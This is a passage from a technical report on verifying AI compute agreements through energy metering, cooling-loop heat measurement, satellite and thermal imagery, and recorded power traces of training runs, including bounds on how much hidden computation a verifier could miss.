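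The overhead estimate comes from 25 readings of a chip that was doing no work, in conditions ranging from before any program had started to just after a heavy job. The readings ran from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. Extending each end by 5 percent for possible meter error gives a range 41.2 watts wide.

These inputs are enough to reproduce the headline result. At 42 percent declared utilization, the chip performs 131 trillion declared operations a second. The energy use of each operation is uncertain by 1.09 picojoules, which adds up to 143 joules each second. Adding 41 joules for the overhead gives 184 joules of slack each second, enough for 361 trillion hidden operations at 0.51 picojoules each. The remaining 58 percent of the chip's time has room for 362 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Both limits are 1.16 times the 16-bit peak of 312 trillion.

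At other levels of utilization, one limit is tighter than the other:

| Declared utilization | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Without a meter, the worst case would be 2.00, from a chip that declares no work and runs 8-bit operations for the whole period. The energy reading lowers this to 1.16. It helps most when declared utilization is low. Above 42 percent it adds nothing, because the verifier could calculate the tighter limit from the declaration and the chip's published speed. Large training runs often achieve about 40 percent utilization, close to the 42 percent at which the worst case with a meter occurs.

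1.16 is an upper bound and may be well above what any chip could do. It assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all use as little energy as possible at the same time, and that both kinds of work run at the chip's published peak speeds. The bound falls to 0.91 at the speeds the researchers' own programs reached, which were 247 trillion operations a second in 16-bit and 308 trillion in 8-bit. In a separate experiment, hidden work equal to 0.41 of a chip's capacity passed the energy test, so the true worst case for this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16.

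### What additional knowledge adds

Kimpson and colleagues then calculate how far the bound would fall if the verifier knew more or could justify stronger assumptions. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it. The last column applies the single-chip bound to a facility with 10,000 A100s and shows how long hidden work at that rate would take to reach 10^25 operations, the European threshold.

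| Added condition | Bound | Time to 10^25 hidden operations |
|---|---|---|
| The declared number format is confirmed | 1.16 | 32 days |
| The verifier knows the clock speed and data locality, and re-runs the declared work to measure its cost | 0.34 | 109 days |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in a tested 8-bit language model | 0.071 | 17 months |
| The overhead is that of a chip with a program and data loaded | 0.059 | 21 months |

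#### Re-running the declared work

The verifier can also measure how much energy each declared operation uses by re-running the work on trusted hardware with the same data. This replaces the range of 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules with a single value, plus an allowance for differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's.

The researchers set that allowance at 0.05 picojoules, which gives a bound of 0.34. They repeated their measurements on three more A100s of the same model, and the results agreed within 2 to 3 percent. If the allowance covered only that variation, the bound would be between 0.29 and 0.32. If the verifier's hardware came from a different manufacturer and differed by 0.2 picojoules, the bound would rise to about 0.54, but nobody has measured that difference.

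Small variations among supposedly identical systems are normal. Gregersen and colleagues sometimes saw power shift by up to 10 watts when their cloud provider moved them to another A100. In discussing how temperature affects clock speed, Baker and colleagues note that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day.

Knowing the clock speed is the harder condition to meet. A re-run measures the energy the work uses at the verifier's own clock speed and voltage. If the operator's chips ran at different settings, their actual energy use could differ by the assumed factor of 1.5, and the bound would stay at about 1. Re-execution would then add almost nothing beyond what checking the number format provides, however accurately the verifier measured the energy.

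Kimpson and colleagues describe three ways to establish the clock speed. The chip could report it in a form that the verifier can authenticate, the facility could agree to lock it, or an antenna beside the rack could detect it from the radiation that circuits emit as they switch. Knowing the clock speed would also reveal the voltage, because each chip model has a fixed relationship between the two. None of these methods is ready for use, so a verifier can't currently use them to get the bound below about 1. The researchers don't calculate a separate bound for a verifier who knows the clock speed, partly because they didn't measure how much the voltage matters.

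#### Assuming that hidden work is useful

The largest proportional reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from assuming that the hidden work is useful. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation came from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing of value. For a more realistic figure, the researchers ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model, on real text, with most of the arithmetic in 8-bit integers. The two configurations they tested used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation. The bound uses 2.53, the lower confidence limit for the configuration that used less energy. At that rate, the same energy slack is enough for only about a fifth as many operations.

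Excluding multiplication by zeros is reasonable, but two configurations of one model don't establish the lowest energy per operation for useful work, and Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that they do. The true minimum could be anywhere between the two figures. At 1 picojoule per hidden operation, for example, the bound would be about 0.18 instead of 0.071. The meter doesn't show what the hidden work was, so the verifier would have to justify a minimum energy per operation for every type of computation that the agreement is meant to prevent.

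If the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers instead, each hidden operation takes twice as long and its energy use rises to 0.76 picojoules. The bound then falls from 1.16 to 0.66 without re-execution, and from 0.34 to 0.23 with it. Kimpson and colleagues argue that someone secretly training a frontier model would probably have to use a 16-bit format, because 8-bit integers aren't suitable for it. This argument is plausible for the A100 but weaker for newer chips, which can train in 8-bit floating point.

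#### Narrowing the overhead

The overhead range of 41.2 watts includes readings from a chip that had not yet started a program. A chip that performed the declared work can't have been in that state during the same period. Using only the readings taken with a program and data loaded narrows the range to 31.3 watts and lowers the bound from 0.071 to 0.059. This is the easiest of the later conditions to accept, but on its own it lowers the headline bound only from 1.16 to 1.12.

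Overhead accounts for about 70 percent of what remains at 0.059. If a trusted sensor inside the facility measured it directly, only the 5 percent meter error would remain and the bound would be 0.030.

Even at the 0.059 figure, a facility with 100,000 A100s could perform 10^25 hidden operations in about 63 days. An agreement that relied on this method would have to tolerate an undeclared run of that size, limit the size of declared facilities, or use other evidence to rule one out.

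### Limits of the A100 measurements

All the numerical results come from one GPU model, the A100. The formula should apply to other chips, but its inputs will differ, and one of them, γ, is already larger on recent hardware. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured 1,926 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format and 7,700 trillion in a 4-bit format on a Blackwell chip. Hidden 4-bit work could therefore run four times as fast as declared 16-bit work. If γ rises from 2 to 4 and the A100 energy figures stay the same, the worst case rises from 1.16 to about 1.56. The actual bound for Blackwell could be higher or lower, because nobody has published the energy measurements needed to calculate it.

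The narrow range of clock speeds tested is a more serious gap. The clock stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz throughout the main experiment, well above the point at which Schoonhoven and colleagues saw the A100's voltage begin to rise. The experiments therefore covered only the high-voltage end of the chip's range, although the operator in the model can choose any clock speed. Lower voltages would reduce the energy needed for both declared and hidden work. As a rough illustration, dividing the lower energy figure for declared work and the figure for hidden work by the assumed factor of 1.5 raises the bound from 1.16 to about 1.5. The published bound may be too low in this respect, even though it is conservative in others.

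The energy readings also came from the chip's own counter. Nobody in a laboratory has a reason to falsify them, but their accuracy still matters. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for this counter on the A100, so the researchers borrowed the 5 percent figure for power readings on much older chips. Yang and Adámek (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, found that the built-in power sensor on the A100 and H100 samples only 25 percent of the running time. It is unclear whether the energy counter has the same gap. The experiments ran steady, repetitive work for a second or more at a time, so brief gaps should matter less than they would under a changing load.

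The model also uses only total energy and ignores how power changed over time. If an operator could freely vary the energy used by each operation, a record of power over time would contain no further information about the number of operations. Operators can't do this on real chips, because power and clock speed take time to adjust. Kimpson and colleagues expect that modeling these constraints could tighten the bound, but they haven't done so.

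There doesn't appear to be a published reply to the paper or another numerical bound to compare with its bound. The closest comparison is the V100 calibration experiment, but its error figures describe one estimator's performance on a particular set of jobs, whereas the bound covers everything the measured ranges allow.

Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend the bound from a single chip to a whole facility. If every chip were identical and all the declared work used one format, both limits would grow in proportion to the number of chips, so the single-chip fraction should still apply. But real sites may contain several kinds of chip, and the operator decides how to divide the work and number formats among them.

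A facility meter would also record power that the A100's counter does not measure, including conversion losses and cooling. Uncertainty about this power would widen the overhead range. For example, an extra 20 watts of uncertainty per chip would raise the lowest bound in the table from 0.059 to about 0.084.

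## What heat rejection adds to the electricity reading

Measuring the heat that leaves a data center gives a verifier a second, physically separate measurement of the energy used there. If the cooling system removes more heat than the metered electricity can explain, the site may have a power supply that the verifier doesn't know about. But measuring heat doesn't reduce the uncertainty about energy per operation, because a joule of heat carries no more information about the computation than the joule of electricity it came from. Because of that uncertainty, a verifier can't rule out a good deal of hidden computation, even with a perfect electricity meter.

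### Measuring the heat in a cooling loop

In a water-cooled data center, pumps send cool water to the equipment and the water returns warmer. The heat it carries away is:

Q = ṁ × c × ΔT

The heat carried away by cooling water is Q = ṁcΔT, where Q is the heat removed per second, ṁ is the mass of water flowing per second, c is the specific heat of water (the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, about 4,186 joules) and ΔT is the rise in the water's temperature. Removing 1 megawatt with a rise of 10 kelvins therefore takes 1,000,000 / (4,186 × 10), or about 24 kilograms of water a second. At the same temperature rise, a 100-megawatt site needs about 2,400 kilograms a second, probably divided among many loops.

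The verifier needs a flow meter and two thermometers for each loop. Some ultrasonic flow meters clamp around the outside of a pipe, so the verifier may not have to cut into the operator's plumbing.

If the errors are independent, they combine as follows:

(error in Q / Q)² = (error in ṁ / ṁ)² + (error in ΔT / ΔT)²

Two thermometers that are each accurate to 0.1 kelvin give a temperature difference accurate to about 0.14 kelvin. This error is 1.4 percent of a 10-kelvin rise but 2.8 percent of a 5-kelvin rise. The table shows the formula's results for a site whose servers release 100 megawatts, based on plausible instrument errors and the earlier figure of 1,274 watts for an H100 and its share of the server.

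| Flow error | Error of each thermometer | Temperature rise | Error in heat | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 K | 10 K | 1.7% | 1,400 |
| 1% | 0.1 K | 5 K | 3.0% | 2,400 |
| 2% | 0.3 K | 10 K | 4.7% | 3,700 |
| 2% | 0.3 K | 5 K | 8.7% | 6,800 |

At 40 percent utilization in a 16-bit format, 1,400 H100s would need about seven months to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations, and 6,800 would need about six weeks.

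Averaging over a month removes most of the random noise but none of the calibration error. Dividing the site into 20 equal loops would reduce a 1.7 percent error to about 0.4 percent if each loop's instruments erred independently, but any error common to all the loops would remain. For example, many loops contain water mixed with glycol, which carries several percent less heat per kilogram than pure water, so a verifier who assumed pure water would overestimate the heat in every loop. Sampling the coolant would solve this.

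### Inspectors already do this at nuclear reactors

Nuclear inspectors use the same measurement. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes an "advanced thermohydraulic power monitor" that uses a research reactor's coolant flow and heat extraction to calculate how much plutonium the reactor has produced. Fishman (2024) describes estimating the core power of the McMaster Nuclear Reactor, a 5-megawatt research reactor in Canada, from the water's inlet and outlet temperatures, mass flow and heat capacity.

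Thermal power matters to inspectors because it limits how much plutonium a reactor can make. The IAEA says studies have shown that a research reactor operating below about 25 megawatts of thermal power can't make one "significant quantity" of plutonium (the agency's term for roughly the amount needed for a bomb) in a year. The agency adds that actual production depends on the reactor's design and how the operator runs it.

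Heat can be measured similarly at reactors and data centers, but it is a much less reliable guide to a data center's operations than to a reactor's fissions. Each fission releases nearly the same energy, about 200 million electronvolts, so a reactor's total heat gives a good count of its fissions. The energy a chip uses per operation varies widely, as the 25-fold range on the A100 showed.

Measuring heat accurately also takes work, even at a small reactor. *The Thermal Power Calibration of the SLOWPOKE-2 SMR* (Al Anid, 2025) is a thesis on the experiments and computer modeling needed to calibrate one reactor's thermal power. There doesn't appear to be an equivalent study of an AI data center that estimates computation from coolant flow and temperature and checks the estimate against known jobs.

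### Why the heat doesn't show the training cycle

A training load's once-a-second power swing also appears in the heat inside the chips, but a thermometer in the return pipe detects very little of it because the water already in the loop absorbs the changes.

A simple model treats the loop as a well-mixed tank:

τ × dQ_out/dt = Q_in − Q_out

Q_in is the heat entering the water and Q_out is the heat leaving the loop. τ is the residence time, the mass of water in the loop divided by the mass flowing through it each second. If Q_in rises and falls smoothly with period T, the fraction of the swing that remains in Q_out is:

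1 / √(1 + (2πτ / T)²)

Suppose the 100-megawatt site has about 430 tonnes of water in its loops. At a flow of 2,400 kilograms a second, the residence time is about three minutes. The table shows how much of a 30-megawatt swing would remain.

| Period of the swing | Fraction remaining | Swing in the heat reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.09% | 0.03 MW |
| 1 minute | 5% | 1.6 MW |
| 10 minutes | 47% | 14 MW |
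| 1 hour | 95% | 29 MW |

A one-second cycle would change the temperature of the returning water by about 0.003 kelvin. A shorter loop would preserve slightly more of the swing, but only 0.8 percent would remain with a residence time of 20 seconds.

A verifier could in principle recover a signal this small by averaging thousands of cycles, but this would be difficult because training steps vary in length, thermometers in pipes often take several seconds to respond, and pumps and valves cause their own fluctuations. The model assumes complete mixing, whereas real water moves partly as a column, so some of the cycle might survive close to the chips. However, the main return pipe combines water from thousands of servers at different distances, so the peaks would arrive at different times and largely cancel. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to detect training this way, and there is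 little reason to try when an electricity meter can record the swing directly.

Slower changes do appear in the heat. The start or stop of a large job would be almost fully visible after about ten minutes, and the daily rise and fall of a load that follows users' days and nights would be almost fully visible too. These patterns are weak clues to the type of work, and the electricity reading also contains them, so a heat meter is useful mainly for checking the amount of energy.

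### Comparing the heat with the metered electricity

Baker and colleagues proposed comparing a site's power readings with its heat output to detect power that bypasses the meters. The smallest bypass this could detect depends on the errors in both readings. If the electricity meters at the racks have a standard error of 1 percent and the heat meters 1.7 percent, the difference between the readings at 100 megawatts has a standard error of about 2 megawatts.

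If the verifier raised an alarm whenever the heat exceeded the electricity by more than 4 megawatts, about 2 percent of honest sites would trigger it. These would probably be the same sites every month, until someone recalibrated their instruments. An unmetered supply of 4 megawatts, enough for about 3,100 H100s, would trigger the alarm only half the time, and a 6-megawatt supply about 84 percent of the time.

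On-site generation can be much larger than this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, xAI's data center in Memphis, where the available permits covered 15. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. A meter on the grid connection would not have recorded any electricity the turbines generated, but the heat from the servers they powered would still have entered the cooling system.

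A mismatch doesn't prove that a hidden supply exists, because several ordinary features of a cooling system can produce one:

- **The position of the heat meter.** A chiller uses electricity to move heat from the building's water to the outside, and this electricity becomes heat as well. If the servers release 100 megawatts and the chillers move five units of heat for each unit of electricity, the outdoor side of the chillers carries 120 megawatts. A verifier who compared this with server power alone would find a false excess of 20 percent.
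- **Thermal storage.** Some sites keep tanks of chilled water. A tank holding 10,000 tonnes can absorb about 116 megawatt-hours while warming by 10 kelvins, which is enough to take in 10 megawatts for nearly 12 hours. During that time the chillers remove less heat than the servers produce, and they remove the rest later. Over a month, however, the same amount is only 0.16 percent of the energy used at a steady 100 megawatts. A monthly comparison is therefore much more reliable than an hourly one.
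- **Evaporation.** A cooling tower lowers the temperature of water by letting some of it evaporate. If the water cools by 10 kelvins, up to 1.7 percent of it can evaporate, so a flow meter at the outlet would read lower than one at the inlet. The verifier has to know which side the meter is on.
- **Weather.** Heat passing through the walls matters very little. Ngwerume, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation*, start from a value of 5.4 kilowatts per kelvin for a floor area of 25,000 square meters, so a 20-kelvin difference between indoors and outdoors would move only about 0.1 megawatts. Weather matters more at sites that use outdoor air for cooling on cold days, because that heat never enters the water.

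Equipment that doesn't use the water loop causes a similar gap. If air carries away 20 of the 100 megawatts and the verifier knows this amount only to within 10 percent, that adds 2 megawatts of uncertainty, as much as the instruments do.

There seems to be no published test of this comparison at an AI facility, so the detection rates above depend on the assumed instrument errors. Baker and colleagues list designing suitable analog sensors, or identifying existing ones, as an open problem for their proposal.

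### Liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers

Heat is harder to measure in air than in water. Air carries about a quarter as much heat per kilogram, so removing 1 megawatt with a 10-kelvin rise takes about 100 kilograms of air a second, or more than 80 cubic meters. This air passes through wide openings at uneven speeds, so a few sensors can't measure the flow accurately.

According to the Uptime Institute (2026), an organization that advises data-center operators, most data centers still cool their servers with air blown from units around the edge of the room. At many sites, these units contain coils of chilled water, so a meter on the central water loop can measure the heat. Systems that release warm air directly outdoors have no central loop where the heat can be measured.

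*Direct liquid cooling* brings coolant to metal plates mounted on the chips. The Uptime Institute expects racks that draw about 150 kilowatts or more to need liquid cooling for all or nearly all of their heat. This should make heat metering easier at new AI sites, because more of the heat enters a pipe close to the chips. The coolant usually flows through a coolant distribution unit, which pumps it around the racks and transfers its heat to the building's water. A heat meter there could measure the heat from a group of AI racks separately from that of ordinary servers elsewhere in the building.

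These units typically run on the same kind of battery-backed supply as the servers, so a meter on that supply may count their pump power as IT load.

### Fan power, chiller power and water use

Cooling equipment has its own electricity supply, which is easier to meter than heat. If cooling power were proportional to the servers' heat, the verifier could measure cooling power instead of heat. Many studies of data-center energy use assume a constant ratio between the two.

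Ngwerume and colleagues checked the assumption of a constant ratio between cooling power and the computers' heat against records from Marconi100, an Italian supercomputer. A constant ratio implies a correlation of 1, but the measured correlation was only 0.224. A linear relationship therefore explains only about 5 percent of the variation in either quantity.

One reason is that a cooler may switch on when the temperature passes an upper limit and stay on until the temperature falls below a lower one, so its power depends on the recent past and the weather as well as the current load. When the researchers modeled the switching and the storage of heat, their average error in predicting cooling power fell from 95.8 to 23.5 kilowatts.

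A verifier would need to run this calculation backward, from cooling power to server heat, which the study didn't test. One of its results suggests this would be difficult. When the researchers adjusted the model's thermal properties to fit total cooling power alone, the model predicted cooling power about as well as before, but its average error in rack temperature rose from 2 to more than 15 degrees Celsius. These results come from one site with readings every 15 minutes. The correlation could be higher where the computing load varies more or after a correction for outdoor temperature.

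Water use is another indirect measure. Evaporating a kilogram of water removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a site that removed 100 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporation would lose about 3,600 tonnes of water a day. Cooling towers also remove some heat by warming the air, especially in cold weather, and operators drain some water to stop minerals from building up. A site with dry coolers may evaporate almost nothing at the same load. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) cites earlier work by Lei and Masanet that estimated water use separately for different climates and cooling technologies. A verifier who knew only the water bill could therefore estimate the heat load very roughly at best.

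### Cooling equipment in satellite images

The cooling equipment also limits how much heat a site can remove, and much of it stands outdoors. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment in satellite images, counts the units and their fans, and measures their size. It estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of products, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

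The overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated their total capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts under an industry rule that uses the heat-balance formula with an assumed temperature change of about 5.6 kelvins. Because the temperature change is assumed, the agreement supports the capacity estimate but doesn't show how much heat the towers removed.

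The estimates are usually less exact. Product specifications suggest that true capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the predicted value. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, its predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of that figure, but it had already tuned the model on the same data. Epoch AI expects most of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which seems a better guide for a new site. For a site that draws 100 megawatts, an estimate at the top of that range would be 40 megawatts too high, equivalent to the power used by about 31,000 H100s.

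Mistaking one type of equipment for another can cause much larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size. The model doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

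An error in the power estimate usually carries over to the chip count. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, a figure that depends partly on the cooling model. If the chip types are right but the power estimate is off by up to a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the true number could be anywhere from about 58,000 to 113,000.

Researchers disagree about how useful satellite images are. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Heim and Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are hard to extract from these images. The federation accepts that images can't show chips but considers them useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. From the cooling equipment at Colossus, it estimates about 200 to 500 megawatts; the published figure is 300. It also points out that images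 don't show fan speed. A cooling estimate therefore indicates how much power a site could use, and the verifier still needs a meter to measure actual use. New cooling units at a declared site would be a good reason to ask the operator whether it had added servers.

### Heat in thermal images

Thermal cameras record infrared radiation, so they might show whether a data center's equipment is running. SatVu (2025), which sells thermal satellite images, released an image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, at 3.5 meters per pixel, showing hot cooling systems and substations. SatVu described this as near-real-time activity, but *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reports that the image probably dates from 2023. The article gives the site's power consumption as 700 megawatts.

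SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that thermal satellite images can reveal when a data center begins operating. This use is more plausible than measuring computation. UP42's *SatVu*, a catalog page for images from SatVu's newer satellites, lists the product as surface brightness temperature. Converting that temperature into megawatts would require knowing the area and material of each surface, the wind, and the airflow through the fans. An evaporative cooling tower could release a lot of heat while looking only slightly warm. There doesn't appear to be a published comparison of these images with the metered load of an AI data center.

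Surface temperature can easily mislead, as a dispute over data-center "heat islands" shows. The Star's *Harmful AI datacentres appear to be creating their own microclimates* (2026) describes a preprint that used satellite data from 2004 to 2024 to estimate that the surrounding land surface warmed by an average of 2 degrees Celsius once AI data centers began operating. Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers attribute much of the increase to putting any building on open land. Masley argues that the satellites were measuring the hot surfaces of the buildings themselves, and that the land around them did not warm.

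The objection is serious because a roof warms in sunlight whether or not the servers beneath it are running. A fairer test would compare the finished building in similar weather before and after the operator switched on the servers. Epoch AI already uses thermal drone images for the narrower purpose of determining when a site has started operating.

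## Power traces recorded from training and inference systems

Few public recordings show how real training systems draw power. Most of the evidence comes from power engineers, who study data centers because large, regular swings in load can make generators and transmission lines oscillate. Some measured working chips or substations. Others built models, or described incidents without releasing data, so their figures deserve less weight.

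### One training step across thousands of chips

Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, explain why training makes power rise and fall. The paper comes from engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA and includes measured power from a large production job on racks of H100s. A typical step goes as follows:

1. **Forward pass.** Each chip runs the model on its own share of the data and produces predictions. Its power draw is close to the rated maximum.
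2. **Backward pass.** The chip works back through the model to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error. Power stays high.
3. **Exchange of results.** The chips send these calculated changes, called gradients, over the network and combine them. Their arithmetic units have little to do, and power can fall close to the idle level.
4. **Update.** Every chip applies the same combined change to its weights, and the next step begins.

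In *synchronous training*, no chip starts the next step until all have finished the exchange, so thousands of chips speed up and slow down together. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* illustrates this with a chart with one row per GPU, colored by power. Training produces solid bars of color across all the rows, while ordinary data-center work produces a random pattern.

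Suppose 10,000 chips each spend half their time at 700 watts and half at 140. If they all switch at the same moments, their total power is always 2.8 megawatts above or below its average. If they switch independently, most of the changes cancel, and the total is typically only about 28 kilowatts from its average.

In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a small system. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, on 2, 4, 8 and 16 servers with four H100s each. The standard deviation of the total power grew in proportion to the number of servers, so it would be eight times as large with 16 servers as with 2. It would be less than three times as large if each server's power varied independently.

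The depth of the power swing varies between programs. According to Choukse and colleagues, power falls because the chips run out of calculations, not because they start exchanging results. A program that sends some results while the chips are still calculating therefore has a shorter or shallower dip, but most large jobs still have a significant wait at the end of each step. Asynchronous training avoids this shared wait, but it somewhat reduces accuracy or makes training converge less reliably.

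### From milliseconds to weeks

The fastest changes take milliseconds. GPUs can exceed their rated power for about 50 milliseconds at a time as long as their average over a full second stays within the rating. Choukse and colleagues say that rack power supplies are usually designed to keep these peaks from traveling upstream. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou and colleagues, 2026) also cites fluctuations at 5 to 30 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) during the high-power part of a step. A meter that reports ten times a second can't correctly represent fluctuations above 5 Hz.

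#### The cadence of the steps

The *iteration cadence* is the rate at which steps repeat. "Once a second" is only a rough guide to it, because the length of a step depends on the job. With the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the length is:

step time = 6 × W × B / (n × F × u)

A training step takes about 6WB/(nFu) seconds, where W is the number of weights, B the number of tokens in each step, n the number of chips, F the peak rate of each chip in operations per second and u the utilization. Suppose 16,384 H100s train a model with 405 billion weights on 16 million tokens per step. At 40 percent utilization, each step takes about 6 seconds, so steps repeat at about 0.17 Hz. At the same utilization, a model with 7 billion weights, trained on 1,024 H100s with 4 million tokens per step, would take about 0.4 seconds per step, or about 2.4 Hz.

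The production recording fits this range. Choukse and colleagues found that its fluctuations were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz. They say that power can drop as often as every second or as rarely as every few tens of seconds, depending on job size.

Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, analyzed a version of the same recording and reported a slower rhythm, with the largest dips in power about every 22 seconds (0.045 Hz). The cause of these dips is unclear. Both descriptions can be right, since a recording may contain a fast cycle and a slow one. Sharp, repeated dips also produce harmonics, or signals at whole multiples of their frequency, so the slow dips could account for some of the faster fluctuations.

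Krajacic and colleagues give a formula for the harmonics of a load that switches abruptly between two levels:

A_h = (4 × P_f / hπ) × |sin(hπD)|

When a load alternates between two power levels, the amplitude of each harmonic depends on the difference between the levels and the fraction of each cycle spent at the higher one. If a 100-megawatt load drops to 50 megawatts for half of every second, the amplitudes are about 32 megawatts at 1 Hz, 11 at 3 Hz and 6 at 5 Hz. If the drop lasts only 30 percent of the cycle, a 15-megawatt signal also appears at 2 Hz. Training can therefore leave evenly spaced signals in a recording.

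The paper supports this model with three example load profiles that it describes as real-world traces, but it doesn't identify the facilities. It also says that researchers have typically used square waves because they lacked real-world data. Its results for the grid are simulated.

#### Checkpoints, faults and restarts

A training program periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, so that it can resume after a failure. Morrison and colleagues recorded the average power of the eight GPUs in one server at the start of the OLMo 2 7B training run. Power was steady between checkpoints but fell from over 600 to just over 100 watts per GPU when the program saved one.

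The researchers don't describe a power swing with every training step. Averaging over eight GPUs and over each logging interval may have hidden such swings, or the program may have overlapped calculation and communication well enough to prevent them. A real training run can therefore look nearly flat between checkpoints in this kind of record. The researchers estimated that checkpoints alone could cause thousands of rapid power fluctuations in one run, although they have since made checkpointing faster.

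Morrison and colleagues note that Meta had already described the problem in its 2024 account of Llama 3, when power demand shifted as chips waited for checkpoints or for the exchange of results. Jensen and colleagues estimate that the power draw of a job with 50,000 GPUs might fall from 35 to 7 megawatts during communication, and give Llama 3 as an example. That estimate assumes about 700 watts per GPU and an 80 percent drop. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, for which the same assumptions give a fall from 11.5 to 2.3 megawatts.

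Faults cause power dips at less regular intervals. Because every chip waits for the slowest, one failed GPU or network link can stop the whole job and leave the chips mostly idle until the program reloads a checkpoint. According to Jensen and colleagues, power in large clusters drops every few minutes, often unpredictably, because of checkpoints, restarts, faults or stalled exchanges.

#### The start and end of a run

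In NVIDIA's illustration, power climbs quickly when the job starts, cycles sharply while it runs, and falls quickly at the end. The fine-tuning jobs that Vercellino and colleagues measured took about three minutes to reach full activity because the servers were loading the model and data during that time.

A large run then stays at high power for weeks. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which would take about 78 days on 16,384 chips. Even a utility meter read every fifteen minutes could record when such a run starts and ends, and probably its longer interruptions. But a sustained rise in load isn't enough to identify training, because the operator might have switched on new inference servers.

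### How far the power falls

Published figures for the size of the swing vary widely. Jensen and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that the power draw of large clusters can fall by 80 to 95 percent in a fraction of a second. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, assume an average drop of 30 percent while the chips exchange results.

The higher figures are for chips that stop almost completely. In the OLMo 2 recording, power fell by about 83 percent at each checkpoint. Vercellino and colleagues measured an average of 72.5 watts from an idle H100 and 696 watts under a stress test, so the idle chip drew 90 percent less power. An H100 therefore can't produce a 95 percent drop from its rated power, although another chip might. The 30 percent figure is for an average exchange during training, when some chips may still be calculating.

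Where the meter is also matters, because CPUs, fans and cooling equipment keep drawing power while the GPUs are idle. The table shows the effect of an 80 percent drop in GPU power, using Epoch AI's ratios for a GB200 site and assuming all other power draw stays constant.

| Location of the meter | GPUs' share of the load | Drop in the reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPU supply | 100% | 80% |
| Server | 65% | 52% |
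| All IT equipment | 57% | 46% |
| Grid connection | 41% | 33% |

An 80 percent drop in power at the chip can therefore appear as a drop of about 30 percent at the grid connection. Ko and Zhu didn't derive their figure this way, so the similarity may be a coincidence. If GPU power falls by only 30 percent, power at the grid connection would fall by about 12 percent.

A slow meter reduces the apparent drop further. If GPU power falls by 80 percent for a tenth of a second, a meter on the GPU's supply that averages over one second records a drop of 8 percent.

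### Ko and Zhu's load model

Ko and Zhu built their model to study whether data centers could make a regional grid oscillate. Each job alternates between high and low power, with random variation in the timing and in both power levels. The main settings are:

| Setting | Training | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 0.5–1.5 Hz | 0.3–0.7 Hz |
| Typical variation in cadence between steps | 10% | 10% |
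| Share of each cycle at high power | 55–80% | 70–90% |
| Average drop in power | 30% | 80% |

The 10 percent variation in step time typically adds up to a timing error of about half a cycle after 25 steps, so the power peaks no longer line up with a perfectly regular beat. In the frequency spectrum, the step cadence appears as a broadened peak instead of a sharp line.

Ko and Zhu took the settings from published studies and disturbance reports, not from their own measurements of a facility. They chose the training cadence because grid reports had linked AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz. The step-time formula suggests that this range is too narrow, since the cadence in the 405-billion-weight example is well below it. Kimpson and colleagues use the same settings for training and fine-tuning in their simulated facility, so their results depend partly on how realistic the settings are.

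The fine-tuning model covers only the early part of a job. Ko and Zhu say that power later becomes high and nearly steady because the learning rate falls. This explanation is doubtful, because the learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights and has little effect on the amount of arithmetic.

### Fine-tuning and training measured ten times a second

Vercellino and colleagues measured small jobs directly, so their data provide a better check on those jobs. Their servers, at a US national laboratory, each have four H100s and two CPUs. Software read the power sensors built into both kinds of chip every 0.1 seconds. The readings exclude fans and network equipment. Yang and Adámek found that the H100's built-in power sensor samples only a quarter of the running time, so the readings may also miss brief events.

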